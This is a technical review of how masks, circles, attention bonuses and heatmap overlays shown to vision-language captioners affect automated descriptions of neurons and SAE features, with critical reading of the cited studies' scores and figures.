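The choice of mark affects the result. On the bird task, circles averaged 33.5% across colours and sizes, arrows 28.3%, squares 24.1% and crosses 21.5%. Red circles worked best, although red is common in photographs and purple would stand out more. Shtedritski and colleagues attribute this to how people usually mark pictures. They used a classifier to search about 6 million images from a collection that overlaps with CLIP's training data, checked the 10,000 most promising, and found 70 with hand-drawn marks.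 Only large models seem to learn from such rare examples. With pairing, the largest CLIP model they tried scored 58.2% on the bird task and a small one 19.1%, so researchers can't assume that a small captioner will treat a circle as a pointer.

Red circles can also make CLIP more likely to describe a face as criminal. News outlets circle suspects and missing people, and Shtedritski and colleagues suspect that CLIP learned the association. They had CLIP match 1,000 computer-generated faces to positive, neutral or criminal descriptions. Adding a circle raised the share of criminal descriptions from 63.9% to 80.9% for their largest model. The share rose for every vision transformer they tested but fell slightly for a convolutional model. A captioner with the same bias could label a unit that reacts to faces "suspects".

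A circle also fits long, thin regions poorly. To enclose a branch 200 pixels long, it has to be 200 pixels across, which covers 63% of the area of a 224×224 image. If the branch is 10 pixels thick, it fills only about 6% of the circle, and the bird is probably inside as well. An outline that follows the region would fit much better, but Shtedritski and colleagues' results are for circles, and an irregular red line may not work as well.

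### Moving the attention instead of marking the image

Why should a circle have any effect? Zhuang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *FALIP*, looked at the attention inside CLIP's image encoder and saw that it moved towards marked areas. They propose that this shift is what makes marks work, and they built a method that produces the shift without touching the picture. Attention normally turns a table of scores into weights. FALIP adds a second table, M:

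Softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values that the model computes from its tokens, and d is the length of each key. M is zero except in the class token's row, where the patches inside the chosen box get a bonus that is largest in the middle and fades towards the corners. For example, if 196 patches and the class token all have equal scores, a box covering 16 patches receives 8% of the class token's attention. A bonus of 1 for each of those patches multiplies its weight before rescaling by e, about 2.7, and raises the box's share to 19%.

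On one collection of referring expressions, a fairly small CLIP model found the right object 45.4% of the time with FALIP, 39.7% with the red circle and 41.0% with both. This fits the idea that shifting the model's attention helps and drawing on the image hurts, though it doesn't prove that circles work only by shifting attention. When Zhuang and colleagues added refinements such as combining several prompts, the gap narrowed, with FALIP at 54.9% and the circle at 53.3%.

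Their results on classification matter more for description. A red circle around the animal made CLIP slightly worse at naming dog breeds and bird species, and blurring the surroundings made it considerably worse. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the red paint, which contaminates fine details, and to the blur, which removes much of the background and some of the animal. Blurring did little harm on a dataset of birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds, where losing the background helps. FALIP improved accuracy on all the classification datasets.

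These are still tests of matching. FALIP also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with commercial captioners. It changes only the class token's attention, whereas captioners such as LLaVA pass the patch tokens to their language model. The bonus would therefore reach the text only indirectly unless someone adapted the method.

### Matching marked parts to phrases

Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, use these marks to describe CLIP's visual features in words. They use CLIP's patch features to group an object's patches into parts, such as a dog's snout and ears. They then circle each part in red or blur the area outside it, and match the marked image against phrases written by a language model, such as "a long snout". They use 4,229 phrases for ImageNet, none of which contains a class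 name.

This is closer than referring expressions to describing a unit, although the regions are clusters of patches and not places where one neuron is active. Many different parts received the same phrase, as one would expect if the whole dog still dominated CLIP's encoding of every marked picture. Sammani and Deligiannis solved this with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which spreads the parts over different phrases. A researcher describing neurons can't safely do the same, because the same description may be correct for two units.

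Combining several marks can weaken the side effects of each. A researcher can make one copy of the exemplar with a red circle, one with grey surroundings and one with blurred surroundings, then average their CLIP features. The region appears in all three copies but the red circle in only one, so averaging reduces the circle's effect on the features to a third. Averaging doesn't remove the bird, because it is also in every copy.

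### Three ways to draw a heatmap

Drawing a heatmap starts with rescaling each activation to a number h between 0 and 1. There are three common ways to show h in the image.

A *tint* mixes each pixel with a colour from a scale, often blue for low values and red for high ones. If C(h) is the colour for h and α is the opacity of the paint, then

x′ = (1 − α)x + αC(h)

A *brightness* display darkens the inactive parts down to some minimum β, so that they stay faintly visible:

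x′ = (β + (1 − β)h)x

A *transparency* display lays a plain cover of colour c over the picture and makes it more transparent where the unit is more active:

x′ = hx + (1 − h)c

With a black cover, this is the brightness display with β = 0. It is also the masking formula with h in place of m, so a mask is a heatmap with two levels.

The effect on colour is easiest to see on a single pixel of a green leaf, with red, green and blue values of 60, 160 and 60. In this example, the tint runs linearly from pure blue to pure red at half opacity, β is 0.2, and the cover is white.

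| Display | h = 1 | h = 0.6 | h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tint | Brown (158, 80, 30) | Greyish brown (107, 80, 81) | Blue (30, 80, 158) |
| Brightness | Green (60, 160, 60) | Dark green (41, 109, 41) | Nearly black (12, 32, 12) |
| Transparency | Green (60, 160, 60) | Pale green (138, 198, 138) | White (255, 255, 255) |

A red overlay would make green leaves look brown, so the captioner could describe a unit that reacts to green leaves as reacting to "autumn leaves". The overlay also makes every unit's active region look reddish, so when a unit does react to red, a correct caption of "red" is impossible to tell from a description of the overlay. Showing activation through brightness or transparency preserves the colour only where the activation is highest. An orange at half brightness looks brown, so the weaker parts of an orange unit's region can still mislead the captioner.

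A tint also hides texture. At half opacity, neighbouring pixels that differed by 20 brightness levels differ by only 10, so fur and brickwork lose half their contrast. Some software makes the tint more opaque as activation rises and leaves inactive areas clear. This hides the unit's preferred pattern the most, though that is what the captioner most needs to see. If a map on a coarse grid has hard-edged cells, the captioner may also describe the coloured squares. An outline avoids these problems except under the line.

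Brightness or transparency is therefore usually safer than a tint for a captioner. A tint shows gradations better, and a person can compare the tinted picture with the original. A captioner can do something similar if it receives both, as in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, but the unmarked copy gives it another opportunity to describe the bird.

### What counts as strong

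Rescaling the activations involves a choice that changes the picture as much as the colours do. Plotting software often uses the lowest and highest values in each image:

h = (a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min)

In the 49-cell example, activations of 0, 2, 6 and 10 become 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. As with Otsu's method, dividing every activation by ten doesn't change the result, so an image that barely activates the unit gets as bright a spot as the best exemplar. The problem is worse when the map is nearly flat. If all the activations are between 3.0 and 3.1, the formula stretches that difference over the whole scale, and random variation looks like a clearly stronger response in one corner of the picture.

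Dividing by the unit's highest activation in the whole dataset avoids this. If that maximum is 10, the original example keeps its bright spot and the weak version shows only a faint one, at 0.1. But the scale then depends on a single image. If one strange photograph activates the unit at 100, an ordinary exemplar with a peak of 10 also shows up at 0.1. Dividing by a high percentile instead, and showing everything above it at full strength, makes the scale less sensitive to such outliers.

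If a map's lowest activation is −5, subtracting the lowest value turns −5 into 0 and 0 into 5, so places where the unit isn't active get some colour. Setting negative values to zero first keeps those places dark.

### MAIA's picture and number

MAIA, the GPT-4V agent from Rott Shaham and colleagues, uses a simple two-level version of the brightness display. According to its programming interface, a semi-opaque mask darkens everything except the most active regions, so the bird is dim but still visible. A figure caption in the paper describes the activation values as "overlaid in white". This probably means numbers printed in white on the pictures, not a white heatmap, since the interface returns one activation value with each masked image.

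The activation value is useful because a mask with a separate cut-off for each image can't show that an activation is weak. For example, MAIA can replace a dog in a picture with a lion and run the result through the unit's model again. The new picture will still have a clear area somewhere, so only a fall in the activation value, say from 10 to 2, shows that the unit responds less strongly to it. An ordinary captioner could receive the same value in its prompt.

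MAIA can also have a new copy of GPT-4V, with no record of earlier hypotheses, describe the uncovered regions of the darkened images. Rott Shaham and colleagues added this step to limit confirmation bias, but the new copy is as likely as the old one to name something dimly visible in the darkened area, such as a bird.

It is hard to judge from MAIA's results how well its darkened display works. Rott Shaham and colleagues built synthetic neurons with known labels from a segmentation system, and judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons. But MAIA can also generate and edit images, which MILAN can't, and the tests that removed one tool at a time left the darkening unchanged. Synthetic neurons would be a good way to compare displays. A researcher could build a neuron that responds to branches and count how often the captioner answers "bird" with each display. The error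 rates would probably be lower than for real neurons, because the synthetic neurons' regions have cleaner edges than real activation maps.

Later agents still combine activation maps with activation values. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's interface for newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and keeps a tool that describes highlighted regions. In *AnyBottle*, the agent can request activation values and maps for any image, including ones it has generated, over 25 rounds of experiments.

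### Xu and colleagues' transparent patches

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) gives a captioner graded activations. The study records the activation of neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model with 352,256 neurons in the layers examined, on every image patch. Negative values become 0, the neuron's highest activation becomes 10, and the rest are scaled to whole numbers in between. The more active the neuron is on a patch, the more transparent that patch is in the picture. Because the scale is set for each neuron rather than each image, an image that activates the neuron only weakly has less transparent patches. The captioner, GPT-4o, receives eight worked examples and five such pictures for the neuron, then writes one sentence about what the neuron responds to.

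They had first tried to avoid giving GPT-4o pictures. They used an image model called VQ-GAN to turn each image into a list of code numbers and gave GPT-4o the codes with their activations. This failed, and they say GPT-4o would have needed far more examples to learn what the codes meant.

To see what the overlay contributes, Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the unmarked photographs for two neurons. For one neuron, all five photographs showed rooms, and the explanation was "things related to indoor settings or rooms". With the overlay it became "things related to lamps", which matches the patches where the neuron was active. For the other, the overlay helped GPT-4o recognise that the neuron was mainly active on people. These are two chosen examples, but in the lamp case the overlay clearly moved the caption from the scene to an object in it.

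Scores for a larger set are less encouraging. Xu and colleagues turn each explanation into a map by using a segmentation system to mark the things named in it, with 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside. They then correlate this map with the real activations, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average correlation for 800 neurons that react mainly to images was 0.160, compared with 0.140 when GPT-4o wrote its explanations from randomly chosen images instead of strong exemplars.

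The yes-or-no map accounts for little of the shortfall, at least if real maps resemble the 49-cell example, where marking the four strongest cells gives a correlation of 0.92 and marking all nine active cells gives 0.81. More likely causes are vague explanations, neurons that react to several things, and a segmentation system that marks every person in the picture when the neuron is active on only one. Xu and colleagues didn't score the unmarked photographs the same way, so the figures can't show how much the overlay helped.

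They first asked GPT-4o to predict, from an explanation, how active the neuron would be on each patch, but they report that it couldn't sense the patches and their positions well enough, so they used a segmentation system instead. Predicting activity on each patch is harder than reading an overlay. A model may recognise a lamp in the clear part of a picture but fail to identify which row of patches it is in. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any display that requires the captioner to track exact positions, especially one that shows the map and the photograph side by side.

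### Testing whether the captioner follows the mark

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be much better at locating things. A researcher can test this for the captioner in use without a neuron, using photographs in which people have already outlined objects and parts, such as those in Broden. The researcher draws a false activation map on something other than the main subject, such as the branch under a bird, renders it exactly as for a real unit, and asks the captioner what the marked region contains. Moving the same map to the bird should change the answer. If the caption is "a bird on a branch" both times, the captioner is describing the photograph and ignoring the overlay.

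This is the contextual bias that Ferrando and colleagues describe. It may arise because the image encoder processes the bird as well as the branch, and because captioners learn mostly from captions about the main subject of a picture. A prompt such as "describe only the highlighted area" can help only if the model connects the highlight with the right patches.

The false map should match the real ones in size and softness, because a captioner that passes with a sharp outline around half the picture may still fail with a faint glow on a few patches. Testing several colours also helps, because a model that correctly locates a branch under a red tint may still call it a red branch. If a dimmer background or a stronger blur makes the captioner switch from the bird to the branch, the researcher can use the mildest setting that works, to keep as much of the scene as possible.

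## How masks and heatmaps change the descriptions

A false activation map can show whether a captioner follows a mark, but not whether the mark leads to better descriptions of real units. Testing that requires captioning the same units twice and changing only the display, as Ferrando and colleagues did for thousands of SAE features. Masks did better on two of their four scores and heatmaps mostly did better on the other two, partly because of how the scores work.

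### The same features under two displays

The experiments used three SAEs, two trained on Gemma 3's image encoder (one at a middle layer and one three-quarters of the way through) and one on a middle layer of InternVL3's. In each SAE, 25 features are active on any patch. The captioner was the vision-language model that the encoder belongs to, Gemma 3 27B or InternVL3-14B, and it received five exemplars for each feature. The masked version hid every patch where the feature was inactive. The heatmap version showed the whole photograph under a green overlay that followed the strength of the activation.

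The two prompts are nearly identical. Both ask for one sentence about the highlighted element and tell the captioner to "favor a more general interpretation". The mask prompt also explains that the hidden patches make the picture look pixelated and tells the captioner to ignore this, while the heatmap prompt tells it to ignore the green. Asking for a general answer may hide some of the difference between the displays. A captioner that makes out only a beak in one version and a whole bird in the other could write "bird" for both.

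### Four scores

Ferrando and colleagues scored the captions on photographs that they hadn't used as exemplars and on generated pictures.

The *IoU score* uses a segmentation model to mark what the caption names in the five new photographs that activate the feature most. The score is the average overlap between the marked area and the patches where the feature's activation is above zero.

The *CLIP score* uses the same five photographs with the inactive patches hidden. CLIP turns the caption into a vector t and each masked photograph into a vector v_i, and the score is the average cosine similarity

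(1/5) Σ_i cos(t, v_i)

To compute the *synthetic activation score*, the researchers generate images from the caption with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and run them through the encoder. The score is the feature's average activation on these images.

*AUROC* is the share of pairs, each made up of one generated picture and one random photograph, in which the generated picture activates the feature more. If two generated pictures have activations of 5 and 1 and two random photographs have 2 and 0, the generated picture has the higher activation in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Captions unrelated to the feature would score about 0.5.

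These are the results for the exemplar-based captions:

| Score | Gemma 3 middle, mask | Gemma 3 middle, heatmap | InternVL3 middle, mask | InternVL3 middle, heatmap | Gemma 3 later, mask | Gemma 3 later, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.194 | 0.186 |
| CLIP | 0.190 | 0.187 | 0.199 | 0.187 | 0.188 | 0.187 |
| AUROC | 0.723 | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.782 | 0.857 |
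| Synthetic activation | 0.330 | 0.364 | 0.187 | 0.183 | 1.453 | 1.609 |

For all three SAEs, masks lead on IoU and CLIP, and heatmaps lead on AUROC. On synthetic activation, heatmaps lead by about 10% in both Gemma layers, but masks lead by 2% for InternVL3.

The scores have a narrow range, so some of these gaps matter more than their size suggests. Ferrando and colleagues also produced captions from random vectors, which correspond to no feature. In a sample of 1,000 features from Gemma's middle layer, those captions got an IoU of 0.149, a CLIP score of 0.179 and an AUROC of 0.439. Captions from masked exemplars got 0.206, 0.190 and 0.740. On all three scores, the gap between masks and heatmaps in that layer is roughly a quarter of the gap between random-vector captions and masked ones, but which display does better depends on the score.

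Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the differences between explanation methods were statistically significant, but they did not test the differences between displays. With thousands of features, even a small difference between displays would probably be significant. They published only averages, so readers cannot check this.

### Why the scores disagree

The IoU and CLIP scores both use the activation mask, and so does one of the displays shown to the captioner. A captioner that sees only the active patches can't name a bird outside them, and IoU mostly penalises naming things outside them. The test photographs for the CLIP score also have hidden patches, so a caption that describes the masking ("pixelated brown fur") might match them better than one that doesn't. Both scores ignore activation strength. If a feature is weakly active all over a dog's head and strongly active on the nose,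 a heatmap may lead the captioner to write "dog's nose", which could be the better description but would have a lower IoU than "dog's head".

The scores based on generated pictures have the opposite weakness, because they barely drop when a caption names the surroundings. Suppose a feature is active on a branch that covers 40 patches, next to a bird that covers 60. If the segmentation model works perfectly, "branch" gets an IoU of 1 and "bird" gets 0. "Bird on a branch" gets 0.4 if the model marks both. But Stable Diffusion will draw a branch for "bird on a branch" and often for "bird" too, so all three captions could produce pictures that activate the feature. Comparing against random photographs doesn't separate the captions either, since few of the photographs show birds without branches. "Brown lines", which a captioner might write when it sees only a fragment, could produce an abstract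 drawing that doesn't activate the feature.

Masks could therefore score best on IoU because they prevent captions like "bird", and heatmaps could score best on AUROC because they prevent captions like "brown lines". This explanation fits the table, but Ferrando and colleagues didn't test it. They could test it by generating pictures of birds in flight and comparing how strongly the feature activates on those and on pictures of bare branches.

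There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the CLIP score. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) report that black masks made CLIP and the similar model ALIGN less reliable in preliminary experiments, so they blurred the inactive patches when scoring instead. They give no figures for this. In *From Activation to Intervention*, a vision-language model wrote captions for features of bird photographs from four different sets of evidence. The average CLIP score ranged only from 0.202 to 0.204, and IoU from 0.232 to 0.248. But when the same model used such captions to predict which of two similar photographs activated the feature more, its accuracy ranged from 62.9% to 67.3%, a difference in usefulness that neither standard score reflected.

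Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, similarly found that standard measures of SAE quality didn't correlate with one another, or with an *autointerpretability score* based on how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from a description. This is only a parallel, because these measures rate SAEs, not captions. The autointerpretability score could be useful for comparing displays because it uses graded activations instead of a mask. However, the language model is given each photograph as separate captions of small grid cells, which probably favours local descriptions such as "bark" over ones that depend on the whole scene.

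### Steering

To find out where exemplar-based captions go wrong, Ferrando and colleagues needed a description that didn't depend on exemplars. They got one by steering, in which a language model describes a blank white image after the researchers change the encoder's internal state at every position j to

h_j + αv_i

where h_j is the original state, v_i is the SAE's vector for feature i, and α sets the strength. They chose α using 500 validation features. A black image or random noise in place of the white one gave similar results.

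A caption produced by steering can't mention a bird just because the exemplars contain one. But steering adds the feature everywhere at once, so the language model may describe a pattern that fills the frame, even if the feature is normally active on one small object. This could bias descriptions toward textures and backgrounds. Ferrando and colleagues found that steering was good at bringing out low-level features, which they count as an advantage.

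Steering captions scored about as well as masked exemplars on IoU, with scores of 0.211 for Gemma's middle layer, 0.220 for InternVL3 and 0.204 for Gemma's later layer. Their AUROC scores, in the same order, were 0.675, 0.655 and 0.773, below both displays in all three cases. Larger language models wrote better steering captions, with steady gains as Gemma grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters.

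Steering is weaker on its own, but it can help check other captions. Exemplar-based captions that agreed more closely in meaning with the steering caption tended to have higher AUROC and synthetic activation scores. If a mask produces the caption "branches" and a heatmap produces "bird", a steering caption of "thin twigs" would be a reason to prefer "branches". This check requires access to the encoder's internal state and a language model that reads from that encoder.

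### Backgrounds described as animals

Ferrando and colleagues inspected by hand the 300 features with the largest difference in IoU between the steering caption and the exemplar-based one. The steering caption often described a background accurately where the exemplar-based caption named an animal. To count such cases, they had Gemma 3 27B sort every caption into "background", "animal" or "other". The table gives, for each method, the number of features whose caption was sorted as "animal" while the steering caption was sorted as "background".

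| Captions from | Gemma 3, mask | Gemma 3, heatmap | InternVL3, mask | InternVL3, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars alone | 23 (7.7%) | 125 (47.7%) | 19 (6.3%) | 125 (41.7%) |
| Exemplars with steering | 12 (4.0%) | 116 (38.6%) | 13 (4.3%) | 117 (39.0%) |

With exemplars alone, heatmaps produced more than five times as many of these errors as masks for both models. The printed count of 125 doesn't match the printed 47.7%, because 125 is 41.7% of 300. Either the count should be 143, the percentage should be 41.7%, or the percentage refers to only 262 features. The gap between heatmaps and masks is very large in any case.

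The percentages aren't base rates, because picking features by their difference in IoU favours this kind of mistake: "bird" has almost no overlap with a region of leaves. The 102 extra errors with heatmaps amount to 1.3% of the 7,690 features that are ever active in Gemma's middle layer. There may be many more errors outside the 300, but nobody has counted them. If contextual bias affects a small share of features, a modest improvement on the rest could outweigh it, which is another possible reason why heatmaps lead on AUROC despite having so many of these errors.

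Ferrando and colleagues also don't specify whether they used the same 300 features for both displays. If they picked them separately, the heatmap set would consist of the features on which heatmaps did worst compared with steering, the mask set would consist of different features, and some of the fivefold gap could come from the selection. Steering gets 0% in their table because they count only cases where the steering caption says "background", so the figure doesn't show that steering never mistakes a background for an animal.

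The model that wrote Gemma's captions may also be biased towards describing birds. When Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the blank image without steering, it described a stylised bird in flight, whereas the two smaller versions correctly reported an empty white space. A captioner with this bias might name a bird whenever it couldn't find the highlighted area. But InternVL3's counts are almost the same as Gemma's, so this bias can't be the main cause.

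The colour of the overlay may also contribute to the bias. Many animal photographs have grass or leaves in the background, where a green overlay is hard to see, so the captioner may have overlooked the highlight and described the most prominent thing in the picture. Repeating the test with a magenta overlay, or with one of the brightness displays, would show how much of the bias comes from heatmaps in general and how much from the green overlay. The choice of photographs matters too, because about two-fifths of ImageNet's classes are animals and an animal is therefore often the subject. With street scenes, the captioner would probably describe cars instead.

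### Combining steering with exemplars

The table's second row comes from a hybrid that Ferrando and colleagues call *Steering-informed Top-k*. The captioner receives the five masked or overlaid exemplars as before, but the researchers add αv_i to the encoder's internal state at every position as it processes them. This strengthens the feature in the image representation the captioner uses.

| SAE | IoU, steering alone | IoU, hybrid with mask | IoU, hybrid with heatmap | AUROC, steering alone | AUROC, hybrid with mask | AUROC, hybrid with heatmap |
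|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | 0.211 | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.675 | 0.788 | 0.838 |
| InternVL3, middle | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.203 | 0.655 | 0.823 | 0.833 |
| Gemma 3, later | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.773 | 0.810 | 0.908 |

The hybrid has the best AUROC and synthetic activation in every layer and with either display, but it does not always have the best IoU, although Ferrando and colleagues describe it as best on every score. Steering alone has a higher IoU than the hybrid with heatmaps for all three SAEs, and a higher IoU than the hybrid with masks in Gemma's later layer. The hybrid's large gains are on the generated pictures. For Gemma's middle layer, adding steering to masked exemplars raises the AUROC by 0.065, about as much as switching from masks to heatmaps does, and doing both raises it by 0.115.

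Steering reduces contextual bias much less than the choice of display does. For Gemma, adding steering to heatmaps cut the errors from 125 to 116, while masking the exemplars instead cut them to 23. Strengthening the branch feature is apparently not enough to stop the captioner from naming the bird when it is in plain view.

The experiment didn't test crops, blurred surroundings or outlines. Both captioners are open models from 2025, and newer models may follow a heatmap more reliably.

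### The ring on the wooden table

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a small trial of using GPT-4o to describe SAE features of DINOv2, with a result consistent with the bias count. One feature was active on a wooden surface in a photograph with a ring in the foreground. Given the original photograph and a copy with a heatmap, GPT-4o described the ring. Neither a fuller explanation of the heatmap nor the code that had drawn it made a difference, and removing the original photograph didn't help either.

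They then used the activation map to fade out the inactive parts of the photograph, and GPT-4o named the wood texture. They report that this display worked consistently across a range of features and images, but acknowledge that they had no correct labels to check against and tried only one captioner.

### Masks and heatmaps for a classifier

*A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compared masks and heatmaps as ways to show a captioner which parts of an image a classifier relied on for its prediction. The marked area reflects a whole model's decision on one image, not a single unit's activity, but the captioner similarly has to say what is in it. The captioner also receives the classifier's predicted label and judges whether the area supports that label.

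Their mask has a soft edge. If v is the map's value at a pixel, between 0 and 1, they multiply the pixel by

M = 1 / (1 + exp(α(β − v)))

where β is the cut-off and α controls how abrupt the change is. With α = 25 and β = 0.4, a pixel with a value of 0.3 keeps 8% of its brightness and a pixel with a value of 0.5 keeps 92%. They preferred this to a heatmap because they expected an overlay to hide important details of the object.

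The researchers read the models' answers and decided whether each was acceptable:

| Captioner | Accepted, mask | Accepted, heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.41% | 54.22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.58% | 75.62% |

Masks did better with both captioners, by 25 percentage points for one and 10 for the other, so the advantage depends heavily on the captioner. The judges had also proposed the masks, and the paper doesn't mention hiding from them which display had produced an answer. They checked 200 samples, but none of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of samples, so the exact counts are unclear.

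The cut-off mattered at least as much as the type of display. The captioner and the researchers also scored how well the classifier had focused on the right object. With Gemini, the correlation between their scores was 0.41 for heatmaps and 0.50 for masks with β = 0.4. It rose to 0.64 for masks with β = 0.6, although the paper gives two different values of α for that run. Any comparison of masks with heatmaps therefore depends partly on which versions are compared, and Ferrando and colleagues tried only one of each.

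### Heatmaps and outlines

*From Activation to Intervention* used a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, to compare two ways of marking the active patches in bird photographs: a red-to-blue overlay and coloured outlines. The comparison didn't include masks. The model didn't write captions, but used the marked exemplars to predict which of two new, similar photographs would activate the feature more. It was right 70.6% of the time with overlays and 67.0% with outlines. When it also received pictures showing the effect of strengthening and weakening the feature, accuracy rose to 72.1% with overlays and 70.5% with outlines.

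The results suggest that an overlay separates strong from weak activation more clearly than an outline, particularly when many patches are active. This makes sense because an outline only distinguishes inside from outside. But the result is not very firm. The comparison covers 1,000 pairs from 200 features, and sampling error on each percentage is about 1.5 points. In another experiment with 200 features from the same encoder and photographs, exemplars with overlays gave an accuracy of only 63.4%. Which features are sampled can apparently affect accuracy more than how they are marked.

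The result shows that a current model can get useful information from a heatmap, which GPT-4o failed to do with the ring. It doesn't show whether that model would be free of contextual bias, because a prediction can be right for the wrong reason. For example, if the feature responds to branches and only one of the two photographs has a perched bird, a model that looks for the bird still gets the right answer.

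### Does a mask remove too much context?

Lanza and colleagues argue that black masks remove too much context and make descriptions less accurate. They kept the masks but also gave the captioner a question and answer about each image, which came with their dataset. They then tested how often a caption matched its own exemplars better than all the other captions did. When they measured the match with CLIP, this happened for 45% of their captions and 15% of those from Zhang and colleagues' method, which uses masks without text.

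This is weak evidence against masks. With the added text, the captioner produced 470 captions for purely visual features, compared with 1,391 without it. A caption is more likely to be the best match when there are fewer captions to compete with, and the features that still got a caption may have been the clearest. The questions and answers may also mention the main subject of the photograph, which would tell the captioner about the bird even though the mask had removed it from the picture.

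Tests of object recognition give better evidence that context can help. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that removing the background helped vision-language models when the object was clearly visible, but that keeping it helped when a silhouette covered the object, because the background hinted at what the object was. An active region showing a complete dog is like the clearly visible object, while one showing two patches of brown fur is closer to the silhouette. If the same pattern holds for active regions, masking should improve captions for large, recognisable regions and harm them for small fragments.

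### What each display favours

None of these comparisons sorts the captions from two displays by whether they describe objects, parts or textures. The table below combines their results with the evidence on single displays. "Measured" means someone counted or scored the effect, "example" means a researcher showed one or a few chosen cases, and "inferred" means the effect follows from how the display works or from tests on other tasks.

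| Display | Objects | Parts | Textures, materials and colours | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Easy to name if most of the object is in the region (inferred) | Often hard to recognise: people rejected 40% of part captions (measured, masks only) | Materials do best (measured, masks only); a small piece of an object may become a colour or a line (inferred) | Mostly hidden; an animal replaced the background for 6–8% of selected features (measured) |
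| Crop | May be lost if the crop is tight, as with "canine" (example) | Favoured, as with an aircraft's "nose" and "tail" (example) | Favoured by tight crops, as with "blue" (example) | Limited to what fits in the rectangle (inferred) |
| Blurred surroundings | Large shapes outside the region can still attract the captioner (inferred) | Sharp, with the rest of the object as a faint guide (inferred) | Kept inside the region and removed outside it (inferred) | The general setting remains (inferred) |
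| Outline or circle | The main subject may be named instead of the marked thing (inferred) | CLIP matches names to marked parts better than with crops (measured, matching only) | Kept, but the line's colour may enter the caption (inferred) | Fully visible (inferred) |
| Heatmap overlay | Favoured, including objects outside the region (measured for animals) | The whole object may replace the part (inferred) | A tint weakens colour and contrast (inferred); GPT-4o named a ring instead of the wood (example) | Fully visible; an animal replaced the background for about 42–48% of selected features (measured) |

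The entries for parts and materials under masks come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested only masks. With heatmaps, people might have rejected as many part captions, but because the captioner named the whole animal rather than because it failed to recognise the paw. The entry for circles comes from a test in which CLIP chose among given names. A captioner might do worse, given GPT-4o's trouble with patch positions.

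*One-Step is Enough* (2024), which describes SAE features of an image generator, shows the captioner the nine strongest exemplars both whole and with the inactive regions faded out. The whole picture can help the captioner identify a fragment, and the faded copy shows which part to describe. GPT-4o also had two versions of the ring photograph and still named the ring, but its second version was a heatmap that left the ring visible, whereas a faded copy would have hidden it. None of these studies scored the combination of whole and faded copies against a mask alone, so it's unclear whether the extra context would improve more captions than the visible inactive regions would make worse.

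## Small and fine-grained features

A bird's eye may take up less than 1% of a photograph, and a captioner can fail to identify a unit that reacts to it for two reasons. The activation map may be too coarse to show where the eye is, so the display marks most of the head and the caption becomes "bird's head". The captioner also resizes the picture it receives and may not make out the eye even when the display marks it correctly, which tends to produce vague captions such as "dark spot".

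### How much of the picture one cell covers

On a 7-by-7 map with 32-pixel cells, a 16-by-16-pixel feature fills at most a quarter of a cell, so a mask that shows only that cell is at least three-quarters other content. If the feature is centered on the corner where four cells meet, a mask that shows only the strongest cell hides most of the feature, and a mask that shows all four reveals 4,096 pixels, of which the feature covers 256.

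The unit may still detect the feature well, because the network's earlier layers work at a finer resolution, but the feature's position within the cell is missing.

The table gives cell sizes for several models. The last column is for a photograph 1,024 pixels wide that the software shrinks to the model's input size without cropping.

| Model | Input width (pixels) | Grid | Cell width in the input | Cell width in the photograph |
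|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first group of layers | 224 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 18 |
| ResNet-50, second group | 224 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 37 |
| ResNet-50, third group | 224 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 73 |
| ResNet-50, fourth group | 224 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 146 |
| CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | 336 | 24 × 24 | 14 | 43 |
| DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 in *From Activation to Intervention* | 256 | 16 × 16 | 16 | 64 |
| InternVL3, after merging | 448 | 16 × 16 | 28 | 64 |
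| Gemma 3 | 896 | 64 × 64 | 14 | 16 |

How finely an activation map divides the photograph depends on more than patch width. LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 both use patches 14 pixels wide, but Gemma's patch covers less than half as much of the photograph in each direction because its input is larger. InternVL3 starts with 1,024 patches, also 14 pixels wide, and merges each block of four into one token before passing the tokens to its language model. A unit recorded before the merging has a 32-by-32 map, so it helps to check where the activations came from.

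The 16-pixel feature is 73 pixels wide in the original photograph. It spans half a cell for a unit in ResNet-50's last group of layers and more than four cells for a unit in Gemma 3, which is enough to show its rough shape. For a convolutional network, a researcher can get a finer map by running a 448-pixel version of the image, which doubles the grid to 14 by 14. But this also doubles the size of everything in the picture, so the unit may react differently. An attribution map avoids the problem because it traces the unit's activation back to the pixels.

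### Patches in the wrong place

Researchers working on *prototype networks* have met the same difficulty. ProtoPNet, a classifier from 2019, compares every location of its last grid with a set of learned prototypes and explains its decisions by showing the patches that match. To draw a patch, it enlarges the similarity map with cubic interpolation and puts a box around the highest values.

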